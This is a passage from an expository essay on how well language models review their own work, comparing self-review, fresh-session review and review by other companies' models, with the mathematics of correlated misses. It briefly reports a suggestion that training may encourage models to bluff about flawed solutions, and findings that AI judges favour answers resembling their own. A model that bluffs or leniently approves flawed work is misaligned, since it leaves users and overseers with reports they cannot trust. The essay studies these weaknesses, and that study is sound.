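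Self-preference is therefore weak evidence that models are less likely to flag their own mistakes. Choosing the better of two answers is also a different task from searching one answer for faults. The leniency that Khullar and colleagues found is more relevant because they compared ratings of the same work, changing only where it appeared in the conversation.

### Leniency and the mismatch argument

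Khullar and colleagues compare their findings with commitment bias, which leads people to put more into a failing project because they started it. Commitment bias depends on who made the plan, but the mismatch argument applies even to a reviewer with nothing to defend.

Presenting the bank program as a user's work might make a model stricter about the problems it notices, but the duplicate rule would still match the program's plan.

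Leniency could also lower recall for both local errors and structural flaws without causing the gap between them. Suppose a model reports 80% of the local errors and 32% of the structural flaws in a user's work, and leniency makes it leave out a quarter of each kind that it would otherwise report in its own. It would then report 60% of its own local errors and 24% of its own structural flaws. Structural flaws were already harder for it to find in the user's work, where leniency played no part.

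Leniency toward its own errors would help explain why a model finds small errors but misses structural ones only if the model were more lenient about structural ones. It could be, because a model may have written several pages defending its plan and nothing about its date format, so the conversation contains much more support for the plan. None of these experiments tested this, but comparing Tsui's planning and calculation errors in the two positions would be a first step.

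## Review in a fresh context

If a model is more lenient toward work in its own turns, one remedy is to open a new session and paste the finished artifact into a user message for review. Khullar and colleagues describe this as a fairly easy way to avoid the leniency they found, although a follow-up question in the same session is simpler and can cost less. A new session changes the apparent author, but it also removes the earlier conversation, some of which may be useful to a reviewer.

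### What a new session removes and keeps

A new session is much shorter than the original and leaves out the generator's earlier reasoning and the decisions that the conversation treated as settled. Suppose the user of the bank program asked early on about overlapping files, the model proposed dropping repeated rows, and the user agreed. A reviewer in a new session sees only the resulting code, not that agreement.

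A fresh context doesn't change the model's weights, so the reviewer has the same knowledge, gaps and habits from training. According to *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (2025), models often favor solutions that resemble their own reasoning, and a model's own solution will usually resemble its reasoning in a new session too. In *QED*, An, Ye and colleagues (2026) describe this problem in a system they built to prove open mathematical conjectures. In their earliest attempts, the same model wrote and checked proofs in separate calls and often missed subtle flaws in its own proofs.

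The artifact also contains some of the reasoning from the conversation. The bank program's comments explain the duplicate rule and its tests confirm that it works, so a reviewer who never saw the conversation still reads the author's case for the plan.

### How earlier answers and reasoning affect a reviewer

The case for a new session rests on anchoring, the tendency of an earlier judgment to pull later ones toward it. In *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism*, Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025) measured how strongly a model's own earlier answer affects its next one. They asked Gemma 3 12B, a small Google model, which of two latitudes belonged to a city. They then let it answer again, with its first answer either visible or replaced by "xx". In some conditions they also gave it advice from a fictional second model.

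Gemma changed its answer 13.1% of the time when its first answer was visible and 32.5% of the time when it was hidden. This difference disappeared when the visible answer was attributed to another model. When Gemma's own answer was visible and it received no advice, it never changed that answer.

A model that can't see its first answer is partly guessing again, so more changes don't mean better answers. The confidence ratings are better evidence. Without advice, Gemma's confidence in its first answer was almost exactly right when that answer was hidden, but about 21 percentage points too high when it was visible, even though the visible answer added no information about the city. These were one-word answers to trivia questions, so the effect of a long design discussion could be larger or smaller.

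In a long session, the model's context contains its reasoning as well as its answers. *How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality* (Tu, Ni and Bi, 2026) tested how models judge answers with and without the reasoning that produced them. On one set of factual questions, the small model Qwen3-8B got 77% wrong. When it judged its own answers, it accepted half of the wrong ones when given only the answers and 86% when also given the reasoning.

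Seeing the reasoning had the opposite effect on Claude Sonnet 4.5. It accepted 8% of the wrong answers, down from 29% without the reasoning, apparently because it could find the errors in the reasoning. But it also rejected 44% of the right answers, up from 9%. When DeepSeek-V3.1, a stronger model, had written the reasoning, every judge accepted more answers after reading it.

Tu and colleagues also had models judge their own answers immediately after writing them, and Qwen3-8B accepted 61.4% of its answers. In a separate review, it accepted 61.7% when it saw its earlier reasoning and 53.7% when it didn't. A new session would therefore help this model only if it left out the earlier reasoning. Hiding the reasoning made almost no difference for the larger Qwen3-32B. The models had to give a verdict without reasoning first, which makes them weaker reviewers than most current models.

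Feng, Trinh and colleagues (2026) report a similar effect in *Towards Autonomous Mathematics Research*, which describes Aletheia, Google DeepMind's mathematics agent. The agent's underlying model recognized flaws it had overlooked once they separated the final solution from the reasoning behind it and improved the instructions. They suggest that a long chain of reasoning may lend misleading support to a wrong solution, or that training may encourage models to bluff. They tested neither explanation and made both changes together, so the result shows that the combination helped, but not why.

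The length of a conversation may affect the review even if the conversation contains no defense of the design. *Reasoning Shift* (2026) cut the last 64 tokens from nearly finished chains of reasoning, put extra text or earlier turns in the model's context, and had the model continue. The model was then more likely to stop reasoning and used fewer of the words that accompany self-checking. Even 128 extra tokens had some effect.

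A new session can't shorten the artifact. *More Rejective, Not More Discriminative* (2026) examines how well models judge an agent's planned steps before the agent carries them out. On retail tasks, a reviewer got worse at telling good steps from bad ones as the number it judged at once rose to eight. On a second set of tasks, the decline was too small to distinguish from chance. If the retail result applies more widely, a reviewer of a large program would have trouble even in an otherwise empty session.

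### The Cross-Context Review experiment

Song tested fresh sessions on whole artifacts, using the 30 programs, documents and scripts with 150 planted errors. Claude Opus 4.6 reviewed each artifact three times in each of four ways, for 360 reviews in total. The table gives the averages after Song excluded one run of the single self-review.

| Review | What the reviewer saw | Precision | Recall | F1 |
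|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh session | Artifact only | 31.5% | 27.1% | 28.6% |
| One self-review | Whole conversation | 26.2% | 28.3% | 27.1% |
| Fresh session with request | Original request and artifact | 27.4% | 21.8% | 23.8% |
| Second self-review | Whole conversation and first review | 21.0% | 22.7% | 21.7% |

The fresh session's lead over a single self-review is only 1.5 points. If the two were equally good, chance would produce a difference at least that large about a quarter of the time (p = 0.26). Self-review found slightly more of the errors. The fresh session made fewer findings per artifact (4.5 compared with 5.6) and a larger share of them were right, so at most it gave the user fewer false alarms.

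The first version of Song's paper made much stronger claims, reporting that the fresh session beat every alternative and that the ranking held in all three runs. But the significance tests used only the first run, in which the fresh session scored 37.2% and self-review 25.7%. In the second run, self-review came first with 28.6%, ahead of the fresh session's 25.0%. In the third, the fresh session with the request came first, and the plain fresh session tied with the second self-review.

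Song later found another problem in the records of the third run of the single self-review. The script that wrote the results file already contained 92% of the error descriptions word for word. Song could not confirm that they were the model's unedited output, so the revised paper excludes that run. It had the lowest score of the three, 19.4%, and including it would give the fresh session a statistically significant lead over self-review (p = 0.043).

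The remaining runs aren't verified either, because the records contain no raw model output. Song worked alone and used a single model to write the artifacts, plant the errors and review them. The artifacts and self-reviews were in Korean, but the fresh sessions produced reviews in English. Claude may review better in English, which would favor the fresh sessions, but the matching program compared words in each finding with a Korean description of the error, so it may have failed to credit correct findings in English. Nobody knows which effect is larger.

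### Asking for a second review

Only the fresh session's advantage over a second self-review remained statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons (p = 0.004). Song concludes that anyone who wants a second review should get it in a new session.

That advice is sensible, but the experiment doesn't quite test it. Song compared a second review in the old session with a single review in a new session, where the reviewer had not seen an earlier review. A user who has already done a self-review wants to know how many more errors each option would find, but Song didn't track individual errors from one review to the next.

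The second self-review's low recall may also be misleading. It reported about as many findings as the first (5.5 and 5.6 per artifact), which suggests that the score covers only the second list. A model that can see its first review may avoid repeating what it has already reported. A user who kept both lists would then have found more errors than either score suggests. The drop in precision is harder to dismiss. About four in five findings in the second review matched no planted error, so the user would have had to read many more false alarms, or at least findings that the program counted as false. Song compares the two self-reviews statistically only for the first run, where the difference in F1 was small enough to be due to chance.

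### Which errors each review found

Song reports recall for each type of error, making this one of the few experiments with direct evidence on whether self-review finds small errors but misses structural ones.

| Review | Wrong fact | Contradiction | Unfit for its setting | Likely to mislead a reader | Omission |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh session | 48% | 37% | 13% | 19% | 19% |
| One self-review | 50% | 35% | 18% | 18% | 20% |
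| Fresh session with request | 41% | 31% | 9% | 14% | 13% |
| Second self-review | 40% | 31% | 16% | 12% | 14% |

Self-review found half of the factual errors but only about a fifth of the omissions and of the errors that made an artifact unfit for its setting. The pattern was nearly the same in a fresh session. The gap between the detection rates for factual errors and omissions was 30 points in self-review and 29 in the fresh session, so the conversation that produced the artifact can't have caused much of the gap.

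Severity can't explain the whole pattern either. Self-review found 32% of the critical errors, 32% of the major ones and 22% of the minor ones. If recall had depended on severity alone, recall for every error type would have been between 22% and 32%, but factual errors were far above that range and three of the other types were below it. The fresh session found 40% of the critical errors, but slightly fewer of the major and minor ones than self-review did. Song didn't test these differences for significance.

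The five types correspond only loosely to local errors and structural flaws. The factual errors are mostly local. For example, one line in a program that counts business days excluded Sundays but not Saturdays, and a presentation script credited OpenAI with a technical standard that Anthropic had created. To find a contradiction, a reviewer must compare two passages, and recall for contradictions was in the middle of the range. An artifact that wouldn't work in its intended setting often rests on a mistaken assumption, and an omission can be a missing requirement.

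A sentence that might mislead a reader is a local fault, yet self-review found only 18% of those. The hard types may all require the reviewer to imagine something outside the text, such as a reader, a server or a missing section, whereas a wrong fact conflicts with something the model already knows. This fits the mismatch argument better than it fits an explanation based on span alone.

Every planted error also had a specific location, and none was a plan that was wrong from beginning to end. The matching program may also have exaggerated the gap. A correct finding about a wrong name or number will probably repeat it, but a reviewer can describe an omission in many ways, and the program could easily fail to recognize the description.

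Song's results therefore support a modest version of the title's claim, that a model checking its own work finds wrong facts more readily than omissions and unsuitable assumptions. They don't suggest that a fresh session corrects this imbalance.

### What the reviewer needs to know

The conversation that anchors a reviewer may also contain the facts it needs. Suppose the landlord mentioned, while discussing something else, that all twelve tenants pay the same rent on the same day. A reviewer in the original session can use that remark to find the flaw in the duplicate rule, but one that receives only the program has to think of identical payments on its own. *CodeFuse-CR-Bench* (2025), a test of code review, is based on this argument. It holds that a model needs a description of the change and the problem it was meant to solve, or it can't grasp the purpose of the change and its review will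 be superficial.

*Who Verifies the Tools?* (2026) reports an experiment in which models from other companies reviewed 46 false conclusions that agents had drawn from misleadingly worded tool results. Asking the reviewers a better question, whether the answer was correct, did not reduce the number they wrongly accepted. Giving them the missing facts helped somewhat, but they rejected every false conclusion only when they had both the facts and the better question. The researchers had selected these cases, so the perfect score wouldn't carry over to ordinary work, but the results show that instructions to be critical can't replace missing information.

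In Song's experiment, giving the fresh reviewer the original request seemed to make it worse: its F1 was 23.8% with the request and 28.6% without it. Song suggests that even well-meant background can anchor a reviewer. But the difference narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.057), and in the third run the reviewer with the request did best. Song also planted the errors after the artifacts were finished, so few of them would have come from misreading the request, and a reviewer had little to gain from seeing it.

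In Khullar and colleagues' easier rating task, the fresh reviewer also saw the description of the software problem, and GPT-5 evidently still judged its own code well.

A reviewer can be given the requirements for a piece of work without the reasoning that produced it. In QED, the verifier receives the original problem and the finished proof, but not the prover's reasoning or failed attempts. An and colleagues found that models sometimes proved a slightly different statement from the one they were given, for example by adding an assumption or covering only a special case. The verifier therefore first compares the proved statement with the original word by word. A separate stage then checks the steps, because a single reviewer told to check everything at once tended to miss important problems.

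With GPT-5.5 as both prover and verifier, QED produced 214 candidate proofs and accepted 17, and mathematicians agreed with all 17 acceptances. A model can evidently check its own work strictly when it gets a fresh context, the right documents and a narrow task. But with only 17 cases, the true rate of wrong acceptances could be as high as 16%. The figures also don't include the number of correct proofs the verifier rejected. And few users can state what they want as exactly as a mathematical conjecture is stated.

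Adding background can make AI review worse. In *SWE-PRBench*, Kumar (2026) had eight models review 350 proposed code changes and compared their findings with those of human reviewers. Given the changed lines and a short summary, the models found 15% to 31% of the problems the human reviewers had raised. All eight did worse as Kumar added surrounding code and information about tests. The decline was greatest for problems that depended on nearby unchanged code, even though the extra material should have made those problems easier to find.

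Kumar attributes the decline to diluted attention, but the prompts grew only from about 2,000 to 2,500 tokens, which is still short for these models. The paper also gives two conflicting counts of the changes in each difficulty category, so the result for any one category is uncertain.

The relevance of the context seems to matter more than the amount. In *AACR-Bench* (2026), when a search tool retrieved the wrong parts of a project, the models reliably caught only problems visible in the changed lines, such as spelling errors and coding style violations. A reviewer can thus miss structural flaws because it lacks the relevant files, regardless of its attitude to the author. In *Improving LLM-Based Go Code Review through Issue-List Generation and Context Augmentation* (2026), adding relevant context, in this case neighboring and similar code, helped slightly. It raised the share of reviews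 that led to exactly the expected repair by 3.8 percentage points when the reviewer listed every problem, and by 1.2 points when it reported only the main one.

A long history also doesn't always harm a model's later work. In *ChainSWE* (2026), agents fixed a series of bugs with or without the conversation from earlier fixes. Average accuracy was almost the same, but GPT-5.5 scored 46.8% with the history and 42.2% without it. Replacing the history with a summary generally made agents less reliable, probably because the summary lost details. A briefing written by the generator for the reviewer could also omit important details, and it is unlikely to include assumptions the generator did not identify.

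A safer briefing would include the user's own words about what the work is for, the facts about its setting, and any documents it must agree with. It would leave out the generator's arguments for its design. For the bank program, the reviewer would get the landlord's messages, including the remark about rent, and a sample of the bank's files. None of these studies tested this exact combination on structural flaws. The recommendation is based on the finding that missing facts cause wrong approvals, and on weaker evidence that seeing the generator's reasoning does too.

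A model that is given the reviewer's findings in the original session may give them too much weight. In an experiment by Kumaran and colleagues, Gemma couldn't see its first answer when a fictional adviser disagreed with it, and it lowered its confidence about two and a half times as much as the adviser's stated accuracy justified. A model that wouldn't have questioned its plan unprompted may abandon a sound one because a reviewer objected. It makes sense to ask for a concrete case in which the plan fails before changing the plan.

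Song's own paper shows how much a review depends on what the reviewer receives. A fresh session reviewed the draft and found 15 errors, including figures in the abstract that contradicted the tables. Another session then found that 7 of the 15 references had invented or incorrect author names and that three more references were missing. The first version still went out with the false claim that the ranking held in all three runs. A reviewer would have needed the results of each run to check that claim, and Song found the mistake only after returning to those records for a later project.

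## Review by a different model

Unlike a fresh session of the generator, a different model has different weights, usually trained by another company. If the two models overlook different errors, each review catches some that the other misses; otherwise, the second review mostly repeats the first.

Two reviewers have correlated misses when they overlook the same errors more often than they would by chance. Some correlation is almost unavoidable, even between reviewers who never communicate, because some errors are harder to find than others.

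### The mathematics of correlated misses

The theory comes from engineers who worried about software in aircraft and reactors. In N-version programming, separate teams write the same program and all the versions run together, so the majority can outvote one that fails. Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, worked out how often such versions would fail on the same input. Littlewood, Popov and colleagues (2000), in *Modelling the effects of combining diverse software fault detection techniques*, showed that the same mathematics applies to finding faults in a single program, as a reviewer does.

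Let *m*(*x*) be the probability that a reviewer misses flaw *x*. Suppose two like reviewers, such as two fresh sessions of one model, examine the work separately. Each misses flaw *x* with probability *m*(*x*), so both miss it with probability *m*(*x*)². The share of all flaws that both miss is the average of *m*(*x*)², and the average of a square equals the square of the average plus the variance:

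share missed by both = (mean of *m*)² + variance of *m*.

The first term is the product of the two reviewers' overall miss rates. The variance measures how much the flaws differ in difficulty. It is zero only if every flaw is equally hard to find, and Eckhardt and Lee proved that failures are independent only in that case. Otherwise, two similar reviewers together miss more flaws than this product.

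Suppose an artifact has 80 local errors and 20 structural flaws, and a reviewer misses 30% of the local errors and 90% of the structural flaws. That leaves 24 local errors and 18 structural flaws, or 42 of the 100. If two such reviewers miss flaws of each type independently, together they leave 80 × 0.3² = 7.2 local errors and 20 × 0.9² = 16.2 structural flaws, or 23.4 in all. Squaring the overall miss rate of 0.42 gives only about 18. The difference is 100 times the variance of the miss rate across flaws, which is 0.8 × (0.3 − 0.42)² + 0.2 × (0.9 − 0.42)² = 0.0576.

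A flaw that one reviewer missed is probably hard to find, so the second reviewer misses 56% of the flaws that got past the first, compared with 42% of flaws in general.

Repeating the review also raises the share of remaining flaws that are structural, from 43% after one review to 69% after two and 87% after three. Most of what remains is then the kind of flaw this reviewer rarely finds, but the artifact looks nearly clean to the user because the number of new findings falls from 58 to about 19 and then 7.

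In *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, Littlewood and Miller (1989) extended the theory to versions that teams develop by different methods. For two unlike reviewers, A and B, the formula becomes

share missed by both = mean of *m*<sub>A</sub> × mean of *m*<sub>B</sub> + covariance of *m*<sub>A</sub> and *m*<sub>B</sub>.

The covariance is positive if the flaws that are hard for A also tend to be hard for B, and negative if they tend to be easy for B. In the example, suppose reviewer B misses half of each kind of flaw. B alone misses more flaws than A alone, but A and B together miss fewer than two A's would.

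| Reviewers | Local errors left | Structural flaws left | Total left | Structural share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One A | 24 | 18 | 42 | 43% |
| Two A | 7.2 | 16.2 | 23.4 | 69% |
| One B | 40 | 10 | 50 | 20% |
| One A and one B | 12 | 9 | 21 | 43% |
| Two B | 20 | 5 | 25 | 20% |

The mixed pair leaves the fewest flaws in total, but two B reviewers leave the fewest structural ones. If structural flaws caused most of the harm, two B reviewers would be the best choice. Littlewood and colleagues account for differences in harm by weighting each fault according to how often it makes the program fail.

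A different model is a better second reviewer only if it also catches enough flaws. If B missed 70% of each kind, A and B together would leave 29.4 flaws, which is more than two A reviewers would. In this example, once B misses more than about 56% of each kind, its independence no longer makes up for the flaws it misses.

Two reviewers who use different methods can miss fewer faults together than they would if their misses were independent. Littlewood and colleagues used data from an experiment in which 27 computer science students read the code of two railway-signaling programs, each with eight planted faults, and 36 others tested the programs by running them. On the second program, the readers missed 44% of the faults on average and the testers missed 49%. From the miss rates for each fault, Littlewood and colleagues calculated that two readers would miss 25.3% of the faults, two testers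 32.9%, and one of each 17.9%. If the reader's and tester's misses were independent, that mixed pair would miss 21.7%.

This happened because the two methods tended to miss different faults. Across both programs, readers missed 70% of the faults in code that handled subroutes (sections of a train's path), while testers missed 29%. On the other faults, readers missed 33% and testers 55%. The best pair therefore depends on which faults are present. If half of the faults had involved subroutes instead of a quarter, two testers would have missed 19.2% of all faults, slightly fewer than the 19.4% missed by a reader and a tester.

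Two language models reading the same text with the same instructions differ less than reading a program differs from running it, so a negative covariance between the two models is much less likely. The models may also lack the same information for reasons unrelated to their weights. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026) cites earlier work by Bishop that identified ambiguities and omissions in the specification as important sources of shared faults. If nobody tells either reviewer of the bank program that twelve tenants pay the same rent on the same day, switching to another company's model won't supply that fact.

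### Independent programmers, shared faults

The classic warning against assuming independence is an experiment in Knight and Leveson's *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986). Twenty-seven students at two American universities each wrote a program from the same specification, without discussing it with one another. The program had to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. Each version had to pass 200 random tests, and Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 on a million more.

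Six of the programs never failed, and even the worst failed on fewer than 1% of the tests. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 tests, compared with the roughly 126 expected from their individual failure rates if failures were independent. On two tests, eight programs failed at once.

About half of the 45 faults involved more than one program, and these shared faults were generally subtler. The faults that weren't shared included a wrong array index and a function that returned no value in one case. In one shared fault, four programmers compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles themselves, which works in exact arithmetic but not at the limited precision the program used. In another, more than one programmer overlooked one of the two ways three points can lie on a straight line.

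The unshared faults resemble Reason's slips, and the shared ones resemble his mistakes. Someone who believes that comparing cosines is safe will presumably also approve it in a colleague's program, so misconceptions are likely to make reviewers miss the same faults too. However, Knight and Leveson studied people writing programs rather than reviewing them, and most of these faults were still local by span. Testing may also have removed most of the ordinary slips before the experiment began, which would make shared faults look more common than they were at first.

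Advocates of N-version programming disputed the experiment, and Knight and Leveson answered them in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*. In the original paper, they acknowledged that their result may not extend to other programs. The versions were only 327 to 1,004 lines long, and most of the students had little professional experience.

*Modelling software design diversity* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2001) reports that groups of three of these programs, deciding by majority vote, were on average about ten times as reliable as single programs, though some groups were less reliable than some single programs. So a second version usually helps, but multiplying the two versions' failure rates doesn't reliably predict how often both will fail together.

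### Reviewers from other companies

In *When Does a Second Model Help?*, Song (2026) tested outside reviewers on Claude's 30 artifacts from the fresh-session experiment, with the same 150 planted errors. The reviewers were OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and two Google models, Gemini 2.5 Pro and the lighter, cheaper Gemini 2.5 Flash. Each reviewed every artifact three times with the user's original request and three times without it. The earlier Claude reviews brought the total to 900 sessions. Song excluded 14 failed outside sessions and the self-review run with doubtful records.

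The table gives the averages for reviewers that saw only the artifact.

| Reviewer | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 27.5% | 39.8% | 32.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 29.2% | 29.3% | 29.0% |
| Claude, fresh session | 31.5% | 27.1% | 28.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 34.2% | 23.9% | 27.0% |

GPT-5.4's lead over Claude in F1 was not statistically significant. Gemini 2.5 Flash did no better than Claude's ordinary self-review (27.1%), and its F1 fell to 24.0% when it also saw the request. Anyone who picks a cheap model from another company just for an independent opinion may get a worse review than the generator could have given.

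A user who can run two reviews cares more about how many errors they find together. In the first run, a fresh Claude session found 56 errors and GPT-5.4 found 64. Both found 35 of the same errors, so together they found 85 of the 150, or 56.7%. Two fresh Claude sessions together found 64, or 42.7%. The difference of 14 percentage points was statistically significant (p = 0.006), with a 95% confidence interval from 6.7 to 22 points.

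The result was similar for ordinary self-review. Claude's self-review and a GPT-5.4 review together found 77 errors, while two rounds of self-review in the same session found 53.

These figures come from a favorable run. Claude's three fresh runs found 56, 37 and 29 errors, so the second Claude review in the comparison was much weaker than the first and found only eight new errors. Across all the runs, every pair of Claude and GPT-5.4 reviews found more of the errors (44.7% to 56.7%) than any pair of Claude reviews (30.0% to 42.7%). These pairs reuse the same runs, so they aren't independent confirmations.

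Claude and GPT-5.4 tended to miss the same errors. If their misses had been independent, they would have shared about 56 × 64 ÷ 150 = 24 findings instead of 35, and both would have missed about 54 errors instead of 65. The two Claude sessions overlapped even more, sharing about twice as many findings as chance would predict.

Song also compared the overlap between pairs of reviews, meaning the number of errors both found divided by the number found by at least one. It averaged 52% between two fresh Claude sessions, 60% between a fresh session and a self-review, and 46% between Claude and GPT-5.4. So opening a new session didn't noticeably change which errors Claude found, and switching models changed the errors found only a little. Overlap also depends on how many errors each reviewer finds, so these percentages are only a rough measure of how differently the models review.

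Adding the findings of a third model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, raised the number of errors found only from 85 to 87. Together, the three companies' models still missed 63 errors.

### Which errors the outside reviewers found

If self-review misses omissions and bad assumptions because of something specific to the model that produced the work, an outside model should catch noticeably more of them. The table gives Song's recall for each type of error. In this comparison, the outside reviewers had the original request and Claude did not.

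| Type of error | Claude, fresh session | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong fact | 48% | 35% | 48% | 58% |
| Contradiction | 37% | 33% | 38% | 53% |
| Unfit for its setting | 13% | 9% | 9% | 26% |
| Likely to mislead a reader | 19% | 7% | 16% | 34% |
| Omission | 19% | 17% | 14% | 21% |

GPT-5.4 found twice as many of the errors that made an artifact unfit for its setting as Claude did. This is the best sign here that a different model can help with mistaken assumptions. But GPT-5.4 found hardly more omissions than Claude, even though it could compare the artifact with the user's request. The gap between its detection rates for wrong facts and omissions was 37 percentage points, even wider than Claude's. Song didn't test these differences for significance.

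All four reviewers were best at finding wrong facts and much worse at finding omissions, so this gap, at least, isn't specific to a model reviewing its own work. In the invented example's terms, omissions have a high *m*(*x*) for every reviewer, which is when a second reviewer helps least.

Which model reviewed better also depended on the type of artifact. On programs, the fresh Claude session had an F1 of 40.7%, compared with 29.8% for GPT-5.4 with the same instructions. On technical documents, GPT-5.4 scored 40.7% and Claude 24.5%. Claude may have done better on programs because they were written in its own style, but the experiment can't confirm this.

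Outside reviewers also raised false alarms because of gaps in their own knowledge. A keyword search identified 187 of their 1,995 false alarms as this kind. In 136 of these, the reviewer wrongly said that a tool or feature Claude had used did not exist. A reviewer with older training data than the generator will probably make such errors more often.

Song's paper also includes a small test of design-level review. Three leading models audited two software libraries from the viewpoints of an attacker, a defender and an architect. Findings from different models overlapped by 16% to 21% for the attacker's view but only about 7% to 8% for the architect's. Different models may therefore notice quite different design problems. But nobody checked whether the findings were real, and models that each raise many unfounded objections will also overlap very little.

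### Difference or capability?

GPT-5.4 may have helped because it differs from Claude or because it is a better reviewer. Song compared the mixed pair, Claude and GPT-5.4, with two GPT-5.4 reviews on the 29 artifacts for which every session succeeded. The mixed pair found 82 of 145 errors, and the two GPT-5.4 reviews found 76. The difference of 4.1 percentage points was not significant (p = 0.18, confidence interval −2.1 to 10.3).

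In the invented example, suppose reviewer C has trouble with the same kinds of flaw as A but misses fewer of them, overlooking 20% of the local errors and 60% of the structural flaws. Two A reviewers leave 23.4 flaws, A and C together leave 15.6, and two C reviewers leave 10.4. Because two C reviewers do better than the mixed pair, the mixed pair's advantage over two A reviewers is not evidence that using different models helped in itself.

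A cleaner experiment would have two models of similar ability each write half of the artifacts and review both halves. If each model reviewed the other's work better than its own, then having a reviewer different from the author would matter. If one model reviewed both halves better, capability would be the more likely explanation. Song's experiment can't separate the two explanations because Claude wrote everything and each level of capability had only one outside model.

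As in the fresh-session comparison, the matching program may have failed to credit some of Claude's English-language findings, which would exaggerate GPT-5.4's contribution. GPT-5.4 also ran in a tool that could read files in its working directory, and Song has no record of which directory that was. It could therefore have had access to the answer key, although none of its findings mentions the key.

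Song also reanalyzed older results on natural errors and found no clear advantage for the mixed pair. The dataset included 649 wrong responses from GPT-4 and Llama 2 70B, and reviewers judged whether each response contained an error. Replacing one of two same-model reviews with one by Claude 3 Opus raised recall by 0.5 percentage points, with a confidence interval from −1.2 to 2.2. The reviewers were early 2024 models and gave only a verdict on each response, so newer models that list specific errors might do better. For now, the evidence for using a mixed pair comes mainly from tests with planted errors.

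### Better models make more similar errors

As models improve, each one misses less, but different models' errors also seem to become more alike. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared models' answers to multiple-choice questions on two public leaderboards. On one, with 71 models, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected if they picked among the wrong answers at random. On the other, with 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%.

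Models from the same company agreed on wrong answers more often, but so did accurate models from different companies. On the first leaderboard, agreement was about 2 percentage points higher when both models came from the same company, and 13.5 points higher when both were one standard deviation more accurate than average. On the second leaderboard, the increases were 6.6 and 5 points. Whether two models come from different companies is therefore only a rough guide to how independent their errors are.

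Random choice is a low baseline for how often two models will pick the same wrong answer, because some wrong answers are more tempting than others. If one option looks right to anybody who half remembers the subject, two models can both choose it without having anything special in common. The variance in Eckhardt and Lee's formula reflects the same effect.

Kim and colleagues also show that when one model marked another's answers without an answer key, it accepted wrong answers that matched its own. This made less accurate models look better than they were, especially if they came from the same company as the model marking them.

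Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, addressed a complication in comparing strong models, which is that two accurate models agree often just because both are usually right. Their measure is

similarity = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement).

In a simple version of the measure, two models agree when both are right or both are wrong. If each is right 90% of the time, chance agreement is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82%. If they agree on 91% of questions, their similarity is (0.91 − 0.82) ÷ (1 − 0.82) = 0.5. The full measure also includes which wrong answer each model chose and how much probability it gave to every option.

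Goel and colleagues applied it to 130 models and compared each with models of similar accuracy from other developers. Similarity rose with capability. Question difficulty didn't seem to explain much of the trend, but the researchers didn't establish its cause.

In the same study, judges also gave higher scores to models whose errors were similar to their own, even after adjusting for accuracy. Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of the small Qwen2.5-7B's answers as correct and 67% of Llama-3.1-70B's, although Llama was more accurate on the multiple-choice version of the questions (51% compared with 41%). So using a different model as the judge doesn't necessarily remove the self-preference problem.

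*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) also found that different models make correlated errors. Nine models classified about 1,000 items, and the average correlation between two models' errors was 0.39. The paper converts this to an equivalent number of independent judges with the formula *k* ÷ (1 + (*k* − 1)*ρ*), where *k* is the number of judges and *ρ* is the average correlation. For nine judges, this gives 9 ÷ (1 + 8 × 0.39), or about 2.2. All nine models were wrong on 51 items, whereas independent errors would produce fewer than one such item on average.

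*Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) found a correlation of 0.59 between different models' numerical estimates, so 30 estimates were worth only about 1.65 independent ones. Mistakes in the answer key could cause some of this correlation, according to the paper, because every model that gives the right answer then appears to make the same error.

*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters. Part of any such correlation arises because a surprising outcome makes every forecaster wrong in the same direction.

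A weaker model may be a more independent reviewer. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) compared the errors models made when choosing the better of two answers. The errors of leading models from different companies had a correlation of 0.42, about the same as the 0.40 between versions of Gemini. The correlation between a leading model and an open-weight one, which anyone can download, was only 0.07. But the open-weight models also made more errors on this test, and adding them didn't always make the majority vote more accurate.

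These studies measured answers, estimates and verdicts. None of them tested how well models find flaws in a long piece of work, or separated local errors from structural ones. Two models that choose the same wrong option may still notice different problems in a program. But the results make it unlikely that a clean report from a second leading model is fully independent evidence.

### Pooling findings instead of voting

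When models make correlated errors, how the user combines their reviews matters. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 models on legal questions. A majority vote was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4%. When models were wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average, so the majority often outvoted the models that were right.

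Majority voting would be just as harmful in a review. If only one of three models notices that the duplicate rule drops real payments, a user who acts only on majority findings will discard the one that matters. Song's 56.7% includes every error that either reviewer found, so the user has to keep both reviewers' lists.

Review by a different model also produces more false alarms. Fewer than a third of the findings from either Claude or GPT-5.4 matched a planted error, although some of the rest may have been real errors that Song hadn't planted. Sorting the findings by severity would help only a little, because outside reviewers labeled 70% of their correct findings major or critical, but also 55% of those that matched no planted error.

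## Separate reviewers and what they also miss

When several reviewers pool their findings, someone still has to decide which findings matter and whether the work passes. A separate reviewer does this, with its own task, a standard to judge the work by and the power to reject it. A new session or another company's model doesn't automatically come with any of these. In Song's experiments, the outside models returned lists of findings but had no part in deciding whether an artifact passed.

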